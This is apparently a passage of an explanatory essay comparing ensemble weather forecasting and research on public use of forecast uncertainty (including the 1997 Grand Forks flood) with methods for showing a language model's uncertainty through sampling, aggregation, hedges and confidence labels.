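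GenCast is instead trained to turn random noise into a realistic next state of the atmosphere, given the two states before it. It repeats this in 12-hour steps to forecast 15 days. Each sample of noise produces a different forecast, and many of these forecasts make up an ensemble. In tests on the weather of 2019, GenCast did significantly better than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, vertical level and lead time. Its spread was also usually close to the size of its errors.

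Developers can also train a model directly on a probabilistic score. Lang and colleagues used a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole set of forecasts with the weather that occurred. It is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best score on average when its forecasts reflect the real uncertainty. During training, their model made two or four forecasts at a time from the same starting state, using different random noise. The model scored worse if all the forecasts moved to the average than if they spread out over the weather that could really occur.

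The resulting ensemble kept realistic detail through the whole forecast and beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most measures, often by 5 to 20%. Despite its good training score, its runs were too far apart for several variables outside the tropics. Lang and colleagues think this was likely because they took the starting states from the physics-based ensemble, which include extra variation to make up for that system's own shortcomings. Towards the end of the forecast, the AI ensemble was worse at predicting rain, probably because its runs were too close together.

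DeepMind's next model separates two sources of uncertainty. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained four copies of the model independently. The copies disagree where limited training data left room for more than one plausible model. Within each copy, random noise represents the uncertainty that would remain even in the best possible model, because the data never capture the full state of the atmosphere. They trained the copies on the CRPS, and the combined 56-run ensemble outperformed GenCast and produced each forecast eight times as fast.

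Developers don't always have to start again with a blurry model to recover the spread that its first round of training removed. In *ArchesWeatherGen*, Couairon, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to turn single AI forecasts into a range of realistic weather states. The resulting ensemble beat ECMWF's physics-based one on every headline variable of a standard benchmark.

### The slow retirement of the single run

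ECMWF began issuing forecasts in 1979 without any estimate of uncertainty. The Met Office was studying ensembles for month-ahead forecasts by 1986, according to its *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*. ECMWF produced its first operational ensemble in 1992. For most of the next three decades, both centres used ensembles mainly to judge how far to trust a more detailed single run.

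The main reason was computing power. Halving the distance between a model's grid points takes roughly eight times as much computing, because there are four times as many points and the time steps must be half as long. Fifty runs at half the detail therefore take about as much computing as six detailed ones. Centres ran their ensembles on coarser grids to keep the computing manageable, and forecasters often trusted the detailed single run more. But comparisons with the actual weather had shown for some time that the coarser ensembles were significantly better at prediction, as Mylne recounts in the Royal Meteorological Society article.

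ECMWF has now largely completed the move from single runs to ensembles. In June 2023 it reduced the grid spacing of its ensemble from 18 km to 9 km, matching its single "high-resolution forecast" (ECMWF, *Plans for high-resolution forecast (HRES) and ensemble forecast (ENS) control run*). In November 2024 it made the single forecast identical to the ensemble's control run. On 12 May 2026 it removed this duplication by stopping the old control run and giving its name to the former high-resolution forecast (ECMWF, 2026).

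The single run still exists, and users still receive it before the rest of the ensemble, but it no longer has a special status or finer detail than the other 50 runs. ECMWF also upgraded both versions of its AI system that day, one that makes a single forecast and one that makes an ensemble. The AI ensemble still relies on the physics-based system for its starting states, and Mylne warns against discarding physical ensembles too quickly.

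The Met Office has moved to ensembles less completely than some of its announcements suggest. Its *Numerical weather prediction models*, which lists the systems introduced in January 2026, still includes a global single run on a 10 km grid beside an ensemble on a 20 km grid. For the UK, the single run uses a 1.5 km grid and the ensemble a 2.2 km grid. The Met Office's *Using our models to forecast weather* nevertheless calls it the first national weather service to move to fully ensemble-based global and regional forecasting, and Mylne expected in 2025 that the ensembles would match the detail of the single runs in 2026.

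The forecasts the public sees had changed earlier. By 2025 the UK ensemble was the only source for the Met Office's website and app forecasts between 12 hours and four and a half days ahead. Other countries are still investing in single runs. The Meteorological Service of Canada planned to introduce a new global single run in April 2026 that uses an AI model to steer its large-scale weather patterns. It expected the change to extend useful predictions by about half a day at the one-week range.

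Public forecasts would still give single values even after a complete switch to ensembles. The Met Office intends to keep giving the public one forecast and to use its ensembles to identify the most likely outcome. A phone app may therefore still show 21°C for Saturday, although the forecasters will know how widely the runs behind it differed.

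## What the public did with ranges and probabilities

Long after weather services could estimate the uncertainty in each forecast, most public forecasts still gave one temperature and one symbol. Many forecasters believed this was best for the public. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023) lists common objections to showing the uncertainty: people don't understand probabilities, they just need a yes or a no, and admitting doubt will undermine confidence in the forecasts. Developers of AI assistants could raise the same objections. Researchers have tested all three on weather audiences, often with games in which good decisions earn real money.

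### Can people use a range?

Morss, Demuth and Lazo (2008) surveyed the US public about everyday forecasts. When respondents saw a single predicted temperature, most expected the actual temperature to fall within a range around it. A significant majority liked forecasts that expressed uncertainty, and many preferred them to single values. Mylne's review quotes a summary of US surveys in which 70% of people preferred or were willing to receive forecasts that expressed uncertainty, while 7% preferred a single value.

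A bare forecast of "24°C" misleads people less than it might, because they add a range of their own. But they have to guess how wide the range should be, and they can't tell from the number whether the weather is settled. They also have years of experience with wrong forecasts, but few have checked enough of an assistant's historical dates to know how far off a bare "1927" is likely to be.

People can like a range without being able to use it. In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) had 51 students run an imaginary road maintenance company. Each night the students saw a forecast of the minimum temperature and decided whether to spend 1,000 tokens on salting the roads. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a penalty of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, depending on the day of the week. They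 played three games of 30 nights, and the researchers converted the tokens they had left from one game into dollars.

One group saw only the predicted temperature and knew that forecasts missed by about 2°F on average. Another group also saw the likely error for that night, and a third saw both the error and the chance of freezing.

The same forecast can call for different decisions depending on how large the error is likely to be that night. Suppose the forecast is 35°F, three degrees above freezing, and the penalty is 6,000 tokens. If the errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 2°F, the chance of freezing is about 7%, and the average loss from not salting is 400 tokens, less than the salt costs. If the typical error is 4°F, the chance is about 23%, and the average loss is about 1,360 tokens, more than the salt costs.

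Students who saw the nightly error made decisions with higher expected profits and less risk. The advantage was clearest in the first game and weak in the third, partly because the third game had fewer nights on which the extra information would change the best decision. Adding the chance of freezing did not significantly improve results further, even though it saved the students a calculation.

In a later experiment, Roulston and Kaplan paid students for choosing the more likely of two temperature events (*A laboratory-based study of understanding of uncertainty*, 2009). Some saw only the expected temperatures, while others also saw ranges. According to Mylne, students who saw ranges chose the more likely event 85.2% of the time, compared with 68.5% for those who didn't. Most of the difference came from questions where the ranges changed the answer. For example, if Tuesday's forecast is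 20°C give or take 1 and Thursday's is 19°C give or take 5, Thursday is more likely to reach 23°C, although its expected temperature is lower.

In a follow-up experiment, students who also saw ranges did slightly worse on questions they could answer from the single temperature alone. Their gains on the other questions were much larger than this loss.

Students may be unusually comfortable with numbers, so the Met Office supported an online game for the general public. Stephens, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2019), in *The Met Office Weather Game*, had more than 8,000 players decide when and where to sell ice cream. Those who saw the chance of rain scored better on average than those who didn't, and a number such as 40% worked better than a symbol or a label such as "medium". Players who saw only a rain symbol greatly overestimated how likely rain was. For temperature, players made the most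 correct decisions when they saw the most detailed presentation. People who choose to play an online weather game may not be typical either, but Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reports that the benefits of numerical uncertainty don't depend on higher education.

Ripberger and colleagues (2022) reviewed 327 studies of how to communicate probability in forecasts. Mylne quotes their conclusion that, in nearly all the studies they reviewed on this question, replacing definite statements with probabilities led to better decisions, more trust or better understanding. This is a loose standard, because an improvement in any one of the three was enough to meet it. Still, the evidence is strong enough to show that ordinary people can make some use of information about uncertainty.

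### Do people need a yes or a no?

The second objection is that many decisions are binary, such as whether to salt a road. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, quotes a US Army Corps of Engineers general who told atmospheric scientists that 61 models of a storm track were no help and that his organisation needed "less data and more decision-level information".

People facing the same weather can need different answers. *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers* (Gill, 2008) describes a farmer who won't spread fertiliser unless the chance of rain is at least 80%, and an emergency agency that starts an evacuation when the chance of destructive winds is 10%. If a forecaster told them both "yes" only when the chance was above 50%, the farmer would spread fertiliser at a 60% chance of rain and the agency would fail to evacuate at a 30% chance of destructive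 winds, each against their own threshold.

Even people in the same profession act at different probabilities. *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey in which German emergency managers said how likely a storm would have to be before they started preparing. About 30% of them chose a probability of 50% and about 35% chose 70%, so no single warning threshold could suit them all.

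A forecaster who knows the user's costs can turn the odds into good advice, but people may not follow it. LeClerc tested this with another version of the road-salting game, in which salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $6,000. The best strategy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. He analysed the results of 284 students. One group saw only a temperature, a second also saw the chance of freezing, and a third saw that chance as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". A fourth group saw the temperature and a computer's advice on whether to salt.

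LeClerc calculated how much worse each group's decisions were than the best strategy. His main results cover the students who saw 60 nights of fairly accurate forecasts before 60 nights of poor ones.

| What students saw with the temperature | Average shortfall per decision | Trust in the forecasts, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | $330 | 2.14 |
| Advice on whether to salt | $293 | 2.21 |
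| Chance of freezing as a percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Chance of freezing as a frequency | $205 | 2.82 |

Students who always followed the advice would have had no shortfall, yet the advice group did no better, statistically, than the group that saw only a temperature. The researchers hadn't told students how the computer reached its recommendation. It usually recommended salting, and most of those nights stayed above freezing, so the advice must often have looked wrong. A bare yes or no made it hard for students to tell sensible caution from error, though this doesn't show that advice is useless.

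When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who knew it salted less often than students who didn't, even though salting was the right decision on those nights. Many of those who knew the odds seem to have thought a one-in-five chance was low enough to ignore.

### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Gill writes that many users only want to know whether something will happen and may see a probability as an attempt to avoid responsibility. But LeClerc's students had money at stake, and those shown the probability of freezing trusted the forecasts more. This fits the earlier finding that people accept odds from an adviser who sounds sure of them.

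One explanation is that giving the odds makes an inaccurate forecast look less like a mistake. If the forecast is 35°F and the temperature falls to 31°F, someone who saw only "35°F" will think the forecast was wrong about freezing, while someone who also saw "20% chance of freezing" will know that the forecaster had allowed for it.

LeClerc tested the effect of worse forecasts by doubling the size of the errors. The shortfall rose from $140 to $521 per decision in the group that saw only a temperature and from $89 to $320 in the frequency group. Giving the odds therefore limited the damage to decisions, and it also raised trust overall. Trust fell when the errors doubled, but the size of the drop did not differ significantly between the groups, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that giving the odds softened the loss.

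The benefit also depended on which forecasts students saw first. Among students who saw the poor forecasts first, those who knew the odds made no better decisions than the others and didn't trust the forecasts significantly more. When these students later saw the accurate forecasts, they rated their trust in them at 2.36, compared with 2.86 among students who saw the accurate forecasts first. Giving odds may do little to help a source that people already distrust.

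### How people misread ranges and odds

Even a well-calibrated forecast can mislead people who misunderstand what the numbers refer to. Savelli and Joslyn (2013) gave people temperature forecasts with ranges and found that the ranges helped them recognise unreliable forecasts. When the researchers drew the range on a chart, however, some people mistook its ends for the daytime high and the overnight low, and so read an expression of uncertainty as two exact predictions. This mistake is easy to make because weather forecasts often show a high and a low.

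The chance of rain causes a similar problem. Gill describes research by Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) on what people thought a 30% chance of rain meant. Most people in New York, where such forecasts had been common for decades, understood that it meant a 3-in-10 chance. In four European cities where forecasters didn't use probabilities, most people thought rain was certain but would fall for only 30% of the time or over 30% of the area.

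Part of this confusion may come from how researchers ask the question. Juanchich and Sirota (2019) argue that earlier surveys worded the correct answer clumsily. When they replaced it with one saying that a given percentage of simulations predict rain in the area, the vast majority of people chose correctly. Joslyn and colleagues found that forecasters can also prevent some mistakes by adding the chance of no rain, as in "30% chance of rain, 70% chance of no rain".

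Words without numbers are less reliable still. Ripberger and colleagues found that people who take a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1% to 5% are likely to take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean about 10% to 15%. They recommend putting a number beside any such phrase. But numbers can also be too exact. In Met Office research with four focus groups and 60 interviews, people liked percentages, but some thought a figure like 73% suggested too much precision. Their concern was reasonable, since an ensemble of 50 runs can't reliably distinguish 73% from 70%.

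Hurricane maps show how hard it is to draw uncertainty. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around the predicted path of a storm's centre. Gill explains that the cone should stop people from relying on a single line and assuming they are safe if that line doesn't cross their town. But the cone describes only where the centre may go, and damaging wind, rain and flooding often reach far beyond it. The Center sets the cone's width so that about two thirds of the forecast errors from recent years would fall inside it. Like a fixed error bar, the cone therefore doesn't widen for a storm that is unusually hard to predict.

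In August 2004, many Florida residents focused on the line in the middle of Hurricane Charley's forecast cone, which pointed towards Tampa. The storm turned and came ashore about 100 miles further south, still inside the cone. Many viewers also mistake the cone's widening for growth in the storm.

Showing many possible tracks instead avoids that impression, but people then read too much into individual tracks. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) found that people expected more damage at a location if one of the drawn tracks crossed it. The tracks are only a sample, so a town between two of them may be in just as much danger as a town directly under one.

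### The 49-foot forecast at Grand Forks

The Red River flows north between North Dakota and Minnesota through very flat country, so it floods easily. After a winter of record snow, the US National Weather Service published a flood outlook on 28 February 1997. The service forecast that at East Grand Forks, Minnesota, across the river from Grand Forks, the water would peak at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49 feet if the usual amount fell.

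The two numbers came from different assumptions about precipitation and left out other sources of error, although they looked like the ends of a range. According to the National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, the river reached or exceeded the outlook's higher number in 6 of the 12 years that had an outlook between 1980 and 1997, including the 1997 flood. It would have been accurate to say that the river had about an even chance of going above 49 feet.

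Local people read the numbers in many other ways. The policy researcher Roger Pielke interviewed decision makers in May 1997, and *El Niño Policy Issues*, from Oceanography in the 21st Century, quotes his findings. Some expected a crest between 47.5 and 49 feet, some thought it couldn't exceed 49, and others expected exactly 49. Those who allowed for error estimated the error at anywhere from 1 to 6 feet. On 8 April the local newspaper, the *Grand Forks Herald*, reported that experts were forecasting a "maximum 49-foot crest".

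Past experience made the figure seem more reliable than it was. In 1979 the Weather Service had also forecast 49 feet, and the river had reached 48.8. The new forecast was only 0.2 feet above a flood the city had survived, so it reassured many people whom the Weather Service had meant to alarm. Forecasters repeated the 49-foot figure for weeks, even after a blizzard on 5 and 6 April whose effect they had not yet worked out, and some residents concluded that the extra snow had made no difference.

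City officials added a 3-foot margin to the 49-foot forecast and prepared for 52 feet. The National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003) says they had wanted a single number, although the science didn't justify one. Records of earlier floods suggested a forecast error of about 10%, or 5 feet. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.9 feet, the river had about a 27% chance of passing 52 feet. This estimate is rough because it rests on few past floods, none of them as high, but officials might have reconsidered the 3-foot margin if they had seen it.

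The Weather Service issued its first full crest forecast, 50 feet, on 14 April and raised it in small steps to 54 feet by the evening of 18 April. It did so because its forecasters had realised that their method for converting the river's flow into a height was inaccurate above the old record, where they had no measurements. Their estimate of how much water was coming hadn't changed. Each increase encouraged crews to add "just one more foot" to the emergency levees, until it was too late to move people and equipment to protect key buildings or higher neighbourhoods.

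The dikes failed on 18 April, and the river crested at 54.35 feet, 5.35 feet above the outlook's 49 feet. The flood caused about $3.6 billion in damage in the two cities and forced most of their 60,000 residents to leave, though nobody in the area died. One resident sprayed "49 feet my A--" on a ruined house, according to the Associated Press' *Lessons from the flood* (2007).

The outlook wasn't especially bad by the usual standards of flood forecasting. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* shows that crests elsewhere along the river came within 1 to 2 feet of it. The Weather Service had also included cautions, but without indicating how large the error might be, and the number was easy to remember and plan around.

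A much vaguer message worked better for some purposes. In March, the Weather Service told a national press conference to expect "more water than you've ever seen before", and sales of federal flood insurance then rose sharply. The statement was imprecise but true, and it was enough for a homeowner deciding whether to buy insurance. An engineer couldn't have used it to decide how high to build a levee, but "49 feet" without an estimate of the error wasn't enough for that either.

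It is unclear whether a range would have saved the city. When the Weather Service later asked users what they wanted, some preferred a range and others a single best estimate. Some said they would use only the top of any range, and some wanted a range only if it was no more than about two feet wide. A range that reflected the real uncertainty would have been several times wider. Even with better information about the odds, the cities might not have had the time or money to build higher levees. But they could have considered sacrificing some streets to protect the rest of the city, as Fargo did.

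The Weather Service later adopted a system that runs its river model with the weather of many past years and counts how often the river reaches each level. MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reports a forecast from this system that gave the river a 50% chance of reaching 38.6 feet at Fargo. The river crested at a record 40.8 feet that March. Someone who had read 38.6 feet as a maximum would have been badly surprised, but the forecast had given even odds of a higher crest.

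### When audiences reward the wrong forecast

Officials in Grand Forks wanted one number for a decision they had to make. Commercial forecasters also compete for attention, and an exact forecast attracts more of it than an admission that nobody knows yet.

In 2013 the American company AccuWeather began publishing day-by-day forecasts 45 days ahead, and in 2016 it extended them to 90 days. In March, a couple planning a June wedding could look up the temperature and chance of rain for their date. Forecasters can sometimes say that a coming month is likely to be warmer than usual, but they have almost no information about a particular day that far ahead. An honest forecast for that day would give the normal range for the time of year, which is useful but which anyone can get from climate records.

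Such forecasts are also hard to discredit. The company updates them every day, so by June the couple will see a good forecast made a few days earlier. Few people write down what the site predicted in March.

Single model runs can spread in the same way. Many websites publish each run as a coloured map of expected snowfall, which anyone can share on social media. The American GFS model runs four times a day, or 28 times a week. If each run had a 5% chance of showing an enormous snowstorm over a city, and the runs were independent, there would be a 76% chance that at least one run in a week showed it. Real runs resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower. But people are far more likely to share a map showing the enormous snowstorm than the others, and those who see only that map won't know that most runs showed much less snow.

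Competition encouraged forecasters to give precise numbers too early even before social media existed. In late February 2001, computer models showed that a major storm might hit the US East Coast the following weekend. That Wednesday, a television forecaster in Philadelphia said 16 to 20 inches of snow were possible, starting the next Monday. According to the National Research Council, other broadcasters then felt pressure to make definite forecasts earlier than the science allowed, and by Thursday many were giving snow amounts. Airlines cancelled flights before the storm had formed.

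The heaviest snow fell inland and in New England and missed the big cities from New York to Washington. Forecasters had overestimated the storm partly because of competition, but also because a snowstorm had surprised them in January 2000 and they were anxious not to miss another.

Publishing a probability doesn't remove this kind of pressure. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) covers 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. The forecasts overstated the chance of rain overall, especially in the warmer half of the year. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that when the channel forecast a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Local television could be worse. In a test of Kansas City stations, it stayed dry about a third of the time when forecasters had said rain was certain.

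Silver's explanation is that viewers blame a forecaster for unexpected rain but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. Overstating the chance of rain therefore protects the forecaster. It can also help someone who would hate to get wet, but it takes the decision away from everyone else. If carrying an umbrella is one tenth as bad as getting soaked, a person should take one when the chance of rain is above 10%. If the true chance is 5%, they should leave it at home, but a forecast of 20% will persuade them to carry it.

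Bickel and Kim also found that forecasters avoided giving a 50% chance of rain more than six days ahead. According to Silver, commercial forecasters thought 50% would look indecisive, so they changed it to 40% or 60%. Viewers who saw "60%" could not tell that the forecaster had no reason to think rain was more likely than not.

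## Output formats that show what the model does not know

An AI assistant usually gives a single answer, so users don't see what else it might have written. Developers can find out by running the model several times on the same question, because a language model picks its words partly at random and its answers may differ. They then have to choose what to show the user, such as a less precise answer, several answers, or a warning like "I'm not sure". A good format makes people less likely to accept wrong answers but no less likely to accept right ones.

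### Asking the same question twenty times

Suppose a user asks when a town's railway station opened. Before replying, the assistant's software runs the question through the model 20 times, starting fresh each time. Nine of the answers are 1887, five are 1889, three are 1884, and the other three are 1879, 1893 and 1902.

| Possible reply | Share of the 20 answers that fit it |
|---|---|
| "1887" | 45% |
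| "Between 1887 and 1889" | 70% |
| "In the 1880s" | 85% |
| "In the nineteenth century" | 95% |

"In the 1880s" is probably the best of these for most users. Giving the decade instead of the year adds 40 points, while giving the century adds only 10 more and makes the answer ten times as coarse.

These percentages measure how often the model gives an answer, not how likely that answer is to be true. They also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers and gives the first 70% of the time. Halving the temperature raises that to 84%, doubling it lowers it to 60%, and at a temperature of zero the model gives the first answer every time. Weather forecasters base the spread of their starting states on how wrong their measurements tend to be, but a developer can pick any temperature. So the developer has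 to compare the percentages with the model's accuracy on questions with known answers before treating 85% as the chance that an answer is true.

### From many answers to one

The simplest way to combine the answers is to report what they have in common. Yona and colleagues call their version decoding with response aggregation. They sample several answers, then ask a language model to state what the answers share, or to reply "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. This method reduces the three birthdays that ChatGPT gave for Mark Bils to "1958".

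They compared aggregation with telling the model it could say "I don't know". On PaLM 2-M, an older Google model, both methods cut the share of wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%. When told it could decline, the model did so on about 20% of questions. With aggregation, it declined only 7%, and the share of coarse but correct answers rose from about 5% to 20%.

Some of those coarse answers replaced exact ones that were right. By subtraction, exact correct answers fell from about 45% to about 37%. Under the scoring rule described earlier, which multiplies an answer's value by *w* for each coarser step, aggregation scores higher than the ordinary answers if *w* is above roughly 0.53, assuming each coarse answer is one step down. The ordinary answers are better when only exact answers count, as in a pub quiz.

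Aggregation helped most with obscure subjects. The model's exact answers became much less accurate as subjects became less well known, but its accuracy levelled off when coarser answers also counted as correct. Some of this benefit may come from lucky guesses, since coarse answers are easier to guess. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could say "Russia" just because a person's name sounds Russian.

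Outliers also cause problems for aggregation. The 20 answers about the station all give dates between 1879 and 1902, so a summary that kept only what they share would lose the decade because of three outliers. Asking more times makes this worse, since it gives the model more chances to produce an outlier.

The method of Jiang and colleagues, conformal linguistic calibration, lets the developer ignore some outliers and uses questions with known answers to decide how many. It has five steps:

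1. Put the question to the model 100 times.
2. Have a second model list the distinct answers, treating "New York" and "NYC" as the same, and count how often each one occurs.
3. Start a set with the most common answer, then add the others in order of how close they are in meaning. For "When did Brexit happen?", a set that starts with 2020 takes in 2019 before 2016, even if the model gave 2016 more often.
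4. At each stage, have a language model write a statement that fits every answer in the set and none of the answers outside it.
5. Using questions with known answers, find how large a share of the samples a set must contain for its statement to be true as often as the developer wants.

Step 3 keeps the sets easy to describe. "The 1880s" covers 1884, 1887 and 1889, but no natural phrase covers just 1887 and 1902.

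Step 5 resembles the way forecasters widen an ensemble that has proved too narrow. Suppose the developer wants statements to be true 80% of the time, but those that cover 85% of the samples are true only 70% of the time. "In the 1880s" is then too exact, and the reply has to be loosened to something like "in the late nineteenth century". The researchers test each possible cut-off statistically and keep it only if the calibration questions give strong evidence that its error rate is low enough. The resulting guarantee applies on average to questions like the ones used for calibration, not to the answer about this particular station.

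Jiang and colleagues compared their method, which gives coarser replies, with abstention on SimpleQA. Both methods used the same 100 answers from Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. The abstaining version declined to reply when its most common answer did not appear often enough. At matched levels of caution, the coarser replies covered every question and were true far more often than the answers the abstaining version still gave. Llama 3 8B had high confidence on so few SimpleQA questions that abstention could help only a little.

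The small model also gave true answers more often than GPT-4o by answering less specifically. GPT-4o gets 38.2% of SimpleQA right, but it had to give exact answers, so the comparison favors the small model. GPT-4o also wrote the coarser statements, so some of its knowledge may have influenced them. The researchers tried to prevent this by presenting the sampled answers to GPT-4o as the beliefs of an unreliable agent.

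A true answer can still be too vague to be of much use. When asked where Pepi Litman was born, the model most often answered Kiev, which is wrong. The next version, a major centre "in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong. Only "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was true. That might help someone sorting people by country, but not someone looking for a birth record.

The full process takes 100 answers and several further steps for each question, so Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 3,770 examples of the finished rewrites to make a claim less specific in one step. On claims from biographies, the trained versions matched the requested level of confidence better than the model without this training did.

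A developer could also show the user several answers instead of combining them. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) studied how people understand several AI-written passages that may contradict each other. According to the paper's summary, inconsistent passages made people think less of the AI's abilities but improved their understanding of the information, and the benefit was greatest with two passages. In the station example, two answers drawn at random would name different years about 70% of the time, so showing two would often reveal the model's uncertainty. But people who think less of an assistant for showing inconsistent answers may also rate it lower, so preference training could discourage a format that helps them.

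### Hedges help when they are in the right place

A hedge takes less computation than 100 samples because it adds only a few words. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The improvement seems to have come from accepting fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

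Based on this experiment, Microsoft's guidance for designers, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, suggests first-person hedges, including some with a number, such as "I am 60% confident that". It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

Small changes in how an assistant words its uncertainty can greatly change how often people rely on it. In the experiment on capital cities by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on the AI 4% of the time when its reply began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% when it began "It's most likely" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". These figures are rough because there were only 25 participants, but an assistant that writes "most likely" to signal real doubt will probably warn very few people.

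To be useful, hedges also have to appear on wrong answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedge without being asked. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest, but about three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, a reader who went only by how sure they sounded would pick out the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

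*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a puzzle experiment to measure how badly placed hedges affect the people who read them. The researchers started with recordings of a person telling an AI which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place. The person could see the target pattern but not the pieces or the AI's board. The researchers then asked 210 other people to take that person's position, judge the AI's moves, only 36% of which were right, and say whether they would accept them.

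| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The researchers hedged only the wrong moves, which they identified using the correct answers, something a real assistant wouldn't have. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%. People then judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board.

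In the more realistic version, the researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the right one, and added a hedge when the probability was spread over many pieces. This flagged 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. Random hedges would have done almost as well, because 64% of all the moves were wrong. When right moves were hedged by mistake, their acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

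The exact description helped even though it contained no words of doubt. It cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right moves unchanged, because people could compare the piece the AI had placed with the one they had wanted. An assistant could do something similar by saying which event its date refers to. A user who reads "1887, when the first trains ran" can see that the date doesn't refer to the building's completion.

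### Labels, highlights and vaguer wording

Interface designers can also put the warning outside the text. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot conversation. The conversation was about a physics problem, the dose of a blood pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant, and the chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw a label of high or low confidence, some saw "85%" or "30%", some saw icons for sources, and others saw no indicator.

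On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers shown with a high-confidence signal averaged 3.77 and those with a low-confidence signal averaged 3.62. Right answers also averaged almost exactly 3.77, and wrong ones almost exactly 3.62. The researchers had assigned the signals without regard to whether the answers were right, so the signals affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator they had seen no longer mattered. The experiment doesn't show how people would treat labels that had proved reliable over months of use.

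People may also misunderstand what the number means. The eight users Warren and colleagues interviewed differed on whether a confidence percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or how closely it matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer and that there was no need to check it again, so a label such as "85%" could be worse for that user than no label.

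A single label also can't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty, and the others saw it as a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

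Finer marking did not make people more careful. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw no uncertainty markings. Those who saw a score for each step clicked on the links less often (32% versus 56%) and made fewer web searches. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% across groups, with no significant differences.

Shading words doesn't show whether a model is uncertain about the phrasing or the facts. A model may give "opened" and "began service" similar probabilities even when it gives a single year a very high one, and "opened" would then be shaded like a doubtful fact. The three displays also estimated uncertainty in different ways, so the experiment can't separate the effect of finer marking from the effect of better or worse estimates.

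Another option is to change the doubtful words themselves. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 IBM employees short AI-written biographies in which about 43% of the claims were wrong. One group read the original text, and others read versions with the wrong claims highlighted, the right claims highlighted, the wrong claims removed, or the wrong claims made vaguer. In the vaguer version, for example, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

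Readers of the vaguer text rated the AI's trustworthiness at 3.87 out of 5, against 3.22 for the original. They also judged correctly 90% of the time whether a statement about the person was true, compared with 78% for readers of the original and 66% for those who saw the wrong claims highlighted. Only the difference between the vaguer text and the highlighted version was statistically significant. Removing the wrong claims worked about as well as making them vaguer.

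The extra trust was justified in this experiment because the vaguer biographies really were more accurate. But people had identified the errors beforehand, and the researchers had corrected the final text by hand. A real assistant would have to find its own mistakes. Suppose a biography makes 34 exact claims, 15 of them wrong, and the assistant makes 60% of the wrong claims and 20% of the right ones vaguer. About 21 exact claims would remain, and 6 of them would be wrong. The error rate among exact claims would fall from 44% to 29%, but readers could not tell which ones were wrong. If trust rose as much as it did in the experiment, some of the increase would be unjustified.

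### Where the weather comparison breaks down

Twenty matching answers from one model can all repeat the same error. If a local history website misprinted a station's opening year and other sites copied it, the model might give the wrong year every time. Sampling the model again changes only its choice of words, not the text it learned from. Each run of a weather ensemble, by contrast, starts from a different estimate of the atmosphere, though the runs can share faults too. Asking several different models helps less than one might hope, because developers train them on much of the same web text.

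In the puzzle experiment, when Poelitz and colleagues added pieces that resembled the right one, the model's error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the uncertainty it reported barely changed. The model often moved nearly all of its confidence to one look-alike instead of dividing it among them. Similarly, if a town replaced its first station with a second of the same name, all 20 answers could give the date of the wrong building.

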